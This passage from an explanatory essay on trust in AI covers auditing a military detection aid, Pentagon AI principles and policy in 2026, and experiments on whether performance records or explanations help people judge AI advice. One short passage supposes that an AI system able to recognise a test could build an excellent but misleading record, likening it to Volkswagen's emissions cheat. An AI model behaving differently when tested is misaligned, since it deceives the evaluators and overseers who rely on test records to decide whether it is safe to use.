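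The overall figure of 5.6 percent depends on how often crews worked at dusk. A unit that did 80 percent of its searches at dusk could expect to miss 10.4 percent of objects with the same aid (0.8 × 12 plus 0.2 × 4).

The auditor now inspects the training data and finds few images from dusk. This shortage is a likely cause, but she has not proved it. The aid relies partly on heat, and around sunset a parked vehicle and the ground beside it can reach nearly the same temperature, which would weaken that cue however many dusk images the developer added. Retraining the aid with more dusk images and testing it again would show whether the shortage is the cause.

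No explanation of a single alert would have revealed the problem. A missed vehicle sets off no alert, so the operator has nothing to ask about. When the aid finds a vehicle at dusk, the explanation lists heat and tracks, just as it would at noon. The fault shows up only in the miss rate across many cases. Running an explanation tool over hundreds of dusk images might give clues, but that would be a form of audit.

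The auditor's report should give the standard, the software version, the evidence, the result and anything she could not examine. The army can then restrict the aid to daylight, withhold payment until the developer fixes it, or withdraw it. If the developer retrains the aid, the auditor should use new objects for the second test, because the developer may have tuned the aid to the old ones. Knowles and Richards argue that the consequences matter as much as the finding, since people have little reason to trust inspections that never stop anything. Real audits, and the laws that require them, vary in how closely they follow this sequence.

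The sequence also needs repeating as the system and its surroundings change. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has an AI accountability framework that covers design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring.

### The Pentagon's "traceable" principle

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that its AI should be "traceable". Under this principle, the department's engineering should be advanced enough for "relevant personnel" to understand how its AI systems work and how developers build them. Their understanding has to include "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, had proposed the principle in its 2019 *DIB AI Principles supporting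 document*, but with "technical experts" instead of "relevant personnel". The department reaffirmed all five principles in May 2021.

The principle combines understanding with audit, but the understanding concerns how people develop and operate a system, not why it produced a particular output. The principle is therefore closer to auditability than to explanation. "Relevant personnel" could include operators, but the wording doesn't specify who counts or how much they should know.

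In late 2026 the principle still appears to be in force, but it has much less support. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, still describes "Responsible AI" as the Defense Department's way of implementing the 2020 principles. However, the strategy issued in January by the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026), does not mention them. Under the heading "Responsible AI", it instead calls for models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. It orders officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy, lists testing and certification among the areas where they should remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The 2020 principles rest on a memorandum from the defense secretary, so the board could presumably waive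 them too.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) keeps part of the idea. It requires rigorous testing of AI for national security and holds commanders accountable for lawful use. It also requires agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify a system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help auditors know which version they are examining. But the memorandum does not require auditable data sources or design documentation.

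The Pentagon has been slow to carry out its 2022 plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that GAO found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department had reported 378 AI projects, so ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are.

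Outsiders can also see less of the institution than before. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads on the principles, had become the Super Intelligence Office. Its website now names only its two most senior officials, and spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence. By Knowles and Richards's reasoning, this should weaken trust even if internal inspectors are doing good work, because people need to see who has the power to enforce the rules.

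### Reaching the operator

The main objection to relying on audits is that an operator cannot carry one out when an alert appears. She has perhaps ten seconds to act. The auditor's report may run to a hundred pages, and it does not cover that particular alert.

Defenders of audit reply that the user of an AI system does not need to read the audit, because its findings can reach her through certification, training and limits on use. A pilot, for example, does not review the test data for her aircraft. The regulator certifies the design, the flight manual gives her the operating limits, and she trains for that type of aircraft before commanding it. When a serious fault emerges later, the regulator can order airlines to inspect or repair every aircraft of that type.

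For the detection aid, the dusk finding might lead to a rule that a second person must also search every dusk image. If that person found half of the vehicles the aid missed, dusk misses would fall from 24 to 12, or 6 percent, which is just within the standard. Overall misses would fall from 56 to 44. The crew could also practise on scenes in which the aid had failed, and the display could show a warning when the light fades. The operator would then have good reason to trust the aid more at noon than at dusk, which is the kind of distinction Lee and See called resolution. Experiments can test whether people actually adjust their trust when they see a warning or a certification label.

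Audit findings help only if they change what operators do. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Navy jet after another Patriot had hit a British Tornado. Konaev and colleagues report that operators had too little training in telling friendly aircraft from missiles, and that exercises reinforced the army's habit of relying on automation. The battery that shot down the Navy jet was in automatic mode, so when an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", it fired a few seconds later. The crew would have had almost no time to consider an explanation on the screen. A strict rule about when to use automatic mode, practised beforehand, might have prevented the shot.

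The reply does not cover individual false alerts, such as the sun-warmed rock, which an explanation can help the operator catch. Also, an auditor can split the results only by recorded conditions. If nobody noted when there was mud on the lens, a weakness caused by mud would stay hidden in the average.

Audits also go out of date. Konaev and colleagues caution against treating an AI system's trustworthiness as permanent, since some systems keep learning after deployment and all of them meet new conditions. The Pentagon's January strategy makes it harder to keep audits current because it calls for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. If new versions arrive faster than auditors can examine them, crews will be following limits set for an older model. Auditors could quickly repeat the dusk test on each new version, since they already have the standard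 and the method, but that would catch only the weakness they already know about.

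## The case that tested performance matters more than either

Explanations and audits give an operator indirect reasons to depend on a system. A record of how often the system has succeeded at the same task under the same conditions is a more direct reason. Some philosophers and researchers hold that this kind of tested performance is what warrants trust. An operator with such a record can do without an account of the system's reasoning, but should be wary of a system that lacks one, however good the explanation sounds.

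### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Much of the case comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Experience and clinical trials gave them good reason to use both.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers tested large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, expecting them to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate.

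The value of an explanation depends on how well people understand the subject. An engineer's account of why a bridge will hold is good evidence because the relevant physics is nearly complete. Knowledge of disease has many more gaps, and a system trained on patient records learns associations that may not be causal. A doctor who reads a list of those associations may mistake one for a cause she can treat. If she also accepted a less accurate model to get the list, she will miss some diagnoses.

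Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case that both sides can use. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of testing reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care most. They want regulators to approve each AI system for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions, after trials against current practice. That would prevent the misuse only if somebody noticed that the two tasks differ, which is easier with a model people can read.

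### Reliable but opaque

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give this position a philosophical basis they call computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a system's output if it came from a reliable process. A process is reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, a doctor is justified in believing that a dose is right without knowing how the program arrived at it.

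Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining an opaque model only shifts the need for trust from the model to the explanation tool, which is itself software that the user cannot see into. She may believe she understands the model after looking at a heatmap, but she still needs a reason to trust the heatmap.

Durán and Jongsma's claim is limited to whether to believe a system's results. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will probably develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and put safety first, so the program's reliability does not settle what they should do. Durán and Jongsma are also less hostile to transparency than their main argument suggests. They say that trust in a system's results does not require transparency,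 but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) pointed out this tension.

A high test score is not enough for reliability either. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored about 95 percent on some 1,850 identity photographs. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that this could justify calling anyone a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network does not take into account. He therefore adds two kinds of evidence to technical performance: whether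 the system fits established scientific knowledge, and whether other experts have debated, tested and replicated its results. This makes his position more convincing, but it gives up the simple idea that a good record is sufficient.

### Trusting a system as a handler trusts a dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, applies a similar argument to war. People trust one another without seeing into each other's minds, so trust cannot require transparency. If an opaque military system worked as intended in tests under a great many conditions, soldiers could reasonably consider it capable and reliable. If it also held back whenever a target was unclear, they might even call it ethical.

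The comparison with people doesn't fully support Wood's argument. A soldier cannot see into a comrade's mind, but he can ask why she did something, and he can guess a good deal because his own mind works in much the same way. He has less basis for understanding an AI system that fails in ways no human would.

Wood's model is the relationship between a military dog and its handler. The handler cannot explain everything the dog does, but has worked with it long enough to sense when it may misbehave. Wood wants soldiers to help train AI systems in the same way, try to trick or break them, stay involved in their repair, and answer for what the systems do in the field. A soldier who has seen a system fail in training should have a better idea of when to hold it back.

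However, familiarity is not the same as a tested record. Wood acknowledges that pet owners may trust an animal more than an expert would, yet predict its behaviour less well. Attachment can also distort judgement. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. A fault in networked software can also affect many weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistake affects one team. Wood offers no experiment comparing handlers with ordinary users, so for now the proposal is a reasonable idea about training.

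### Showing people outcomes or reasons

Whether a record should determine trust is a separate question from whether people respond to one. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, studied people's responses in two experiments with 1,511 participants. They had posted an earlier version of the paper in November 2021 as *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*

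Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events, including how the two had rated each other, and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then went through the couples again with an AI's estimate for each and could revise their own. Everyone judged 12 couples, two of them for practice, and earned more for better estimates. The AI was right about 79 percent of the time on couples outside its training data, and on average it outperformed the participants.

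The researchers randomly divided participants into six groups. Two groups saw no explanation, two saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's estimates overall, and two saw a chart of the factors behind each estimate. One group in each pair also learned, after every revised estimate, whether the couple had gone on a second date. The feedback came too late to help with that couple, but it could affect how people treated the AI's next estimate.

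Ahn and colleagues measured trust by behaviour, using the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

Suppose a participant first says 30 percent and the AI says 70. If she moves to 50, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. Staying at 30 gives 0, and adopting the AI's figure gives 1. Going past it to 80, which the researchers call overshooting, gives 1.25. Moving away from it to 20, which they call contradicting, gives −0.25. They left out cases where the first estimate was within 15 points of the AI's.

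The table gives 95 percent intervals for the effects on weight of advice, in standard deviations. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

| What participants saw | Experiment 1 (800 people) | Experiment 2 (711 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.163 to 0.443 | 0.103 to 0.439 |
| Factors that mattered overall | 0.009 to 0.289 | −0.078 to 0.257 |
| Factors behind each estimate | −0.004 to 0.273 | −0.030 to 0.304 |

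In both experiments, trust clearly rose when participants saw outcomes. Explanations had a smaller effect, and only one of its four intervals excluded zero, and only by a small margin. Even that result depended on the researchers' cutoff for excluding first estimates close to the AI's figure. Participants did not find the charts confusing, since nobody reported difficulty understanding the system. Still, the intervals for outcomes and explanations overlap, so the size of the difference between the two effects is uncertain. Combining outcomes with explanations had no detectable extra effect.

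Accuracy improved much less than trust. Seeing outcomes reduced participants' errors by 0.058 to 0.265 standard deviations in the first experiment, but in the second the interval ranged from a reduction of 0.169 to an increase of 0.063. Explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy in either experiment.

Ahn and colleagues attribute the small gain to more extreme behaviour. Among people who saw outcomes, overshooting rose from 8.5 to 21.3 percent of cases and contradicting from 3.2 to 6.6 percent. Contradicting the AI made estimates worse, but overshooting did so only when it was large, since the curve they fitted to their data peaks at a weight of about 2. This is partly because they measured error as the distance between the estimate and what happened (0 or 100 percent). If couples have a 70 percent chance of a second date, answering 70 gives an average error of 42 points, while answering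 100 gives 30.

The experiments also do not show that seeing outcomes made trust more discerning, because weight of advice is measured without regard to whether the advice was right. Following the AI more was sensible on average, since it was the better forecaster. But when its advice had made an estimate worse, people who saw outcomes tended to give it less weight the next time. One mistake is weak evidence about a system that is right 79 percent of the time. Ten cases are not much better, since someone who watched ten typical predictions would have about a one in seven chance of seeing at least four mistakes.

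The second experiment repeated the first with a different interface and different recruits, which makes the result more credible. No other team appears to have published a direct replication. The closest follow-up is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026). In its first experiment, people adjusted to how reliable an assistant was. The second withheld the correct answers, and its results suggest that people need those answers to adjust. Earlier studies had found that people could judge an adviser's quality without them, perhaps by noticing how confident the adviser was when it agreed with them. The new experiment reduced such clues by having each person disagree with the assistant on half of the introductory questions. The paper's finding supports the case for tested performance better than Ahn and colleagues' does, because it concerns how well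 people's trust matches the system's reliability.

### Where a record runs out

A system's performance record reflects the conditions in which it was collected. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology gave accurate cancer diagnoses and treatments in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' best judgement. Conditions can also change over time in the same place. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that correctly learns to suspect severe cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the program may start sending people from that area for unnecessary surgery.

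Véliz and colleagues also see a flaw in the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, but many algorithms change as they receive new data.

Rare disasters are even harder to rule out by testing. A system with a 0.003 chance of disaster on each run would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without one, because (1 − 0.003)^1000 is about 0.05. A clean record of that length therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate of three disasters per 1,000 runs. In general, ruling out a rate *p* with 95 percent confidence takes about 3/*p* clean runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe. Safety engineers therefore also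 study how a design could fail, and the US nuclear regulator models thousands of possible reactor failures. To judge the risk of the worst accidents, people need to know something about how the system works.

More testing does not help if a system behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions only then. An AI system that could recognise a test might likewise build up an excellent but misleading record, even if nobody designed it to.

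### Keeping the record current

The natural reply is to keep testing after release and measure more than average success. Rabanser and colleagues developed twelve measures for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. The measures cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, and the harm it does when it breaks rules.

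Their consistency measure can distinguish agents that have the same average success rate. They run each task several times, calculate the share of successes *s*, and score the task (2*s* − 1)². Suppose one agent always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and always fails at the other two. It scores 1 on every task. Another agent, which succeeds four times out of five at every task, scores only 0.36 on each, although both agents succeed 80 percent of the time. A user can learn which two tasks not to give the first agent, but she can never be sure that the second will succeed at the task she gives it.

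Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service tasks and general research tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some tools fail. Overall reliability improved only slightly across those releases, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in research. Models became better at stating how confident they should be on average. On the research tasks, however, they became no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest got worse. Serious rule violations were rare, and the researchers kept them out of the overall score so that good averages could not hide them.

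They recommend repeating tests as conditions change and setting minimum scores before an organisation moves an agent from trial to normal use. This would catch many problems caused by updates and new conditions, though monitoring in use detects failures only after they happen. They also warn that developers could tune agents to the scores without fixing the underlying faults.

Some mistakes never appear in the record. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have harmed the patient, the patient recovers and the case looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial, which compares similar patients with and without the treatment, would expose this kind of error.

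### Who keeps the record

Testing performance requires someone to choose the test cases, decide what counts as success, record the failures and stop the developer from leaving out the embarrassing ones, which are all an auditor's tasks. When an auditor can examine only outputs, the audit is a performance test.

Durán and Jongsma reject audits that try to follow a model's code, since no human can trace everything a complex system does, but their theory allows other kinds. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which builds on the same theory, counts stress tests and public debate among the signs of reliability because they make it "contestable, auditable, and corrigible". Defenders of tested performance and defenders of audit therefore disagree mainly about what auditors should examine. If trust depends on results, training data and design documents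 matter only when they help predict failures or show where to test next, as the shortage of dusk images did for the detection aid.

Operators who can see a system's performance for themselves have an alternative to audit. The participants who saw outcomes in Ahn and colleagues' experiments needed no auditor, because they learned the result of every case within moments. Few operators get such complete and rapid feedback. A soldier using the detection aid would soon notice its false alerts but might never learn about the vehicles it missed, so even after long experience she could trust it too much at dusk.

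## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

Operators who seldom learn how their decisions turned out need another way to recognise a wrong answer, and designers hope explanations will provide one. In experiments, explanations tend to make people say they trust a system a little more, but much less often help them accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones.

How much people say they trust a system can also differ from how much they rely on it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment with an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. Giving people information about the system brought their confidence in it closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

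### Reported trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95 percent interval from 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4 percent of the variation in trust is associated with explainability.

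Atf and Lewis attribute about 78 percent of the variation in correlations between studies to real differences rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, most of them lie between about 0.01 and 0.38 (0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095). The link between explainability and trust may therefore be close to zero in some settings and moderate in others.

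Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. A correlation between people's ratings of a system's explanations and their trust in the system does not show that the explanations caused the trust, because someone who likes a system may rate both highly. It also does not show whether the system deserved the trust.

Experiments that vary the explanation can test cause and effect. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to real Python code. A language model recommended a decision on each. For three changes, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three they also saw a list of reasons, and for the last three they saw the reasons and notes linking each one to highlighted lines of code.

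Average trust, on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, was 3.41 with no reasons, 3.77 with reasons and 3.99 with reasons and notes. Differences this large would appear only about six times in 10,000 if the explanations had no effect (F(2,66) = 8.25, p = 0.0006). In pairwise comparisons, corrected for the number of comparisons, only the difference between reasons with notes and no reasons remained significant. A programming error also paired some code changes with some conditions more often than intended, so part of the effect may come from the code itself.

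*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports a larger effect from a simulated loan-approval task. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.51 with a list of important factors, 3.87 with a more detailed account and 4.22 when people could question the system interactively. But only 15 people took part across the four conditions, so each average rests on about four people. Every participant used two AIs, one right about 90 percent of the time and the other about 65 percent. Participants reportedly accepted the worse AI more readily when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. If a larger study confirmed this, it would be concerning, because explanations would be leading people to accept a system that was wrong about a third of the time.

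Some experiments find that explanations do not increase trust. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) studied 196 people who rated models that read handwritten digits. Ninety-six saw only accuracy percentages, and 100 also saw a coloured map of the cases in which each model was uncertain. The map did not significantly increase trust or satisfaction. People who saw it did put more trust in the more certain of two models with the same accuracy figures, but nobody rated that pair without the map. With a different pair, the percentages alone were enough for people to trust the better model more. Because people rated whole models, these results do not show whether the map helps them spot a model's mistakes.

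### Right advice and wrong advice

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports one of the first experiments to test whether explanations help people judge individual answers. Participants saw eight facts, such as age, education and occupation, about a person in 1994 US census data and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw an AI's prediction and could switch to it. The AI was right in 75 percent of cases, and participants on their own in about 65 percent.

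One group saw only the model's prediction, a second also saw a confidence score showing how often the model was right about similar people, and a third saw a bar chart of Shapley values, each input's share of the credit for the prediction. People who saw the confidence score switched more often when the model was more confident, as calibrated trust requires. People who saw the chart switched about equally often whether the model was confident or not, as did those who saw only the prediction.

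Each of these groups had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the charts. The result for confidence scores is more secure because it also appeared across the 72 people in the first of the paper's two experiments. But the scores did not make final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases in which the AI was unsure were also hard for people, who might doubt the AI's advice without being able to come up with a better answer.

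In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) then reported a much larger experiment. They first pointed out a problem in earlier research. In all eight studies they listed, people decided better with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87 percent. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their results, even if it doesn't help them tell when the AI is wrong.

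Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had help from the AI saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases from the review or a short written argument for an answer.

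The AI's help improved accuracy in all three tasks, but showing explanations along with the AI's confidence score was not significantly better than showing the score alone. For beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone and the AI scored 84 percent. People working with the AI scored 89 percent when they saw its confidence score and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The user in the invented example of the changed display likewise accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

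Improving the explanations did not make people more accurate. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, but people did no better than with the phrases the software chose. The team also tried showing the case for two different answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, as the researchers had hoped, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

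On book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues think participants may have seen it make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less. This fits the earlier suggestion that explanations help most when users have knowledge of their own.

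### Do explanations change people's minds?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a person and an AI disagree. They analysed decisions by 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 university students would finish their degrees or drop out. Participants decided alone, saw the AI's prediction and then decided again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

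One group saw no explanation. The other groups saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards the prediction, shown as colours in the data table, a bar chart or a written description. All three formats contained the same information.

When the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, the participant switched 48 percent of the time if the AI was right and 34 percent of the time if it was wrong. Relative AI reliance was therefore 48 percent and relative self-reliance 66 percent. Final accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent, about what the AI achieved by itself.

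The table splits these disagreements by whether people reported previous experience with AI. As in the invented example, the difference between the two switching rates, given in the last column, measures how well people told good advice from bad.

| Participants and explanation | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, all versions | 51.0% | 40.2% | 10.8 points |
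| No AI experience, written explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| AI experience, all versions | 47.1% | 32.3% | 14.8 points |
| AI experience, written explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |

Written explanations persuaded inexperienced people almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experienced people were harder to mislead with text, but they also missed about half of the chances to correct their own mistakes, and they judged advice no better with text than on average. With bar charts, experienced people followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences between these subgroups statistically, and some of the groups are small, so the bar-chart result could be due to chance.

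They did test how the format affected switching overall. For people without AI experience, a written explanation multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5, although the interval runs from 2 to almost 22. For people with experience, it multiplied them by only about 1.8 (6.5 × 0.28). Coloured highlights had no clear effect on either group.

Gao and colleagues' code-review experiment also measured how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. Participants agreed with 67 percent of them when they saw no reasons, 89 percent when they saw reasons, and 77 percent when they also saw notes on the code. They reported the most trust when they saw both reasons and notes but agreed most often when they saw reasons alone, although the drop from 89 to 77 percent was not significant after correction.

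Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give people more to object to, and that the extra disagreement may be a sign of better calibrated trust. Their experiment cannot show this, because every recommendation matched the software project's actual decision, so every disagreement counted as a mistake. One participant read carefully, thought the AI's reasons contradicted its recommendation to reject a change, and accepted the change, which the project had rejected. Only an experiment that included bad recommendations could show whether such careful reading helps people spot them.

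### Why explanations help in some tasks and not in others

Researchers have offered three accounts of these results, and the accounts make different predictions about what happens when the AI is wrong.

| Account | Effect on wrong answers | What should make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| People treat an explanation as a sign of competence | They accept more of them, as they do with right answers | How impressive the explanation looks |
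| People check only when it is worth the effort | They reject more of them if the explanation makes a hard task much easier to check | Difficulty, readability and rewards |
| Explanations help only if people can use them to verify the answer | They reject more of them only if the explanation can expose the error | Whether the content settles the question |

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe earlier research suggesting that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust. A user may infer that a system that can give reasons is competent. The results for beer reviews and law questions fit this account. So do Spillner and colleagues' results for inexperienced users, who found the same information persuasive in a paragraph but not in a coloured table. Spillner and colleagues compare this to their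 own use of chatbots, where they often notice that an answer has a source but pay little attention to what the source contains.

The account fits the book-review results less well, since explanations there helped people reject wrong answers. It also does not explain why the longest explanations in the code-review experiment led to less agreement than the shorter ones, if that difference is real.

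**The cost of checking.** Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, often without being aware of it. In a simplified version of their idea, a person checks when

chance that the AI is wrong × loss from a mistake > cost of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong 20 percent of the time and each mistake costs the user 50 cents. Checking an answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If checking means solving a difficult puzzle herself, which takes 30 cents of effort, she will accept the answer unchecked. If an explanation cuts that effort to 4 cents, she will check. If the puzzle is easy and takes only 3 cents of effort, she will check with or without an explanation. If a mistake cost her $2, checking would be worth up to 40 cents of effort, and she would solve even the difficult puzzle without an explanation.

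Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes. In the first of five experiments, 340 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Half the participants saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

Without the highlighted route, people accepted wrong answers more often in medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Showing the route reduced this overreliance only in the hardest mazes (50 by 50), so the explanation had to save people a great deal of effort before it changed what they did. The researchers had correctly predicted no effect in the easy mazes, but they had expected a reduction in the medium ones.

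In the other experiments, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and it fell when people earned more for right answers. People also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

Some of Spillner and colleagues' observations support the same conclusion. Participants spent less than five seconds on their second decision in 45 percent of cases, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. The researchers also hid a test in one explanation, which asked readers to choose the wrong option. Eighty-seven percent of the people given the test missed it. The test was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so reading the explanation must have seemed pointless.

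However, the effort involved does not explain why the written explanations did so little to help people judge the AI's advice. People who saw them took about four times as long to make their second decision as people who saw no explanation, so they were evidently reading at least some of the text. Many of them still followed the AI when it was wrong.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers a reason why reading an explanation may not be enough. It argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, which is a different goal from showing how the AI reasoned. Suppose a program reports that 8,633 is not a prime number because it equals 89 × 97. Anyone can do the multiplication and be certain, without knowing how the program found the factors. But a chart showing that a student's poor grades pushed a prediction towards "drop out" does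 not establish whether that student dropped out.

A convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones to come with one. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time, and people find its explanations convincing for 90 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 72 right ones and 16 wrong ones would have convincing explanations. A user who sees a convincing explanation can then be 82 percent sure of the answer (72 out of 88), hardly more than before she read it. If only 10 percent of the wrong answers came with a convincing explanation, she could be 97 percent sure (72 out of 74).

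In the maze experiment, no wrong answer had a valid route, so anyone who followed the line to the end knew whether the AI was right. The law questions were close to the opposite extreme, because a member of Bansal's team wrote a supporting argument for every option, right or wrong, in the same style. Participants could tell the arguments for right answers from those for wrong ones only by doing most of the reasoning needed to answer the question.

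Fok's account fits more of these results than the other two accounts do. It explains both the success with mazes and the failures with incomes, beer reviews and student records. But Fok proposed it to explain earlier experiments, so its fit with those is weak evidence. It could also become impossible to refute if researchers decided whether an explanation was "verifiable" only after seeing whether it had worked, so a fair test would classify the explanations before measuring whether they help.

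The three accounts are also compatible, since each may describe a different part of the same decision. Effort and reward affect whether someone checks an explanation. The content determines what checking can reveal, and the impression of competence may guide people who do not check or cannot interpret what they find. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves suggest that explanations failed in some earlier experiments because they did not make the AI's answers much easier to verify. Repeating their reward experiment with charts of important factors would help separate the accounts. If effort is the main obstacle, people who are paid more for accuracy should reject more of the wrong answers. If the charts contain nothing that could expose an error, higher pay should only make people spend longer reading them.

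Fok also argues that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the system gives. That would sharply limit how much explanations can help an operator. But in some cases they help partially. With the sun-warmed rock, the attribution proved nothing by itself but showed the operator where to look.

### When people distrust the whole system

Besides judging a system's separate answers, people may object to the system itself. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, gave participants a predictive policing task, in which a system uses past crime data to suggest where officers should patrol. The title comes from a participant's comment.

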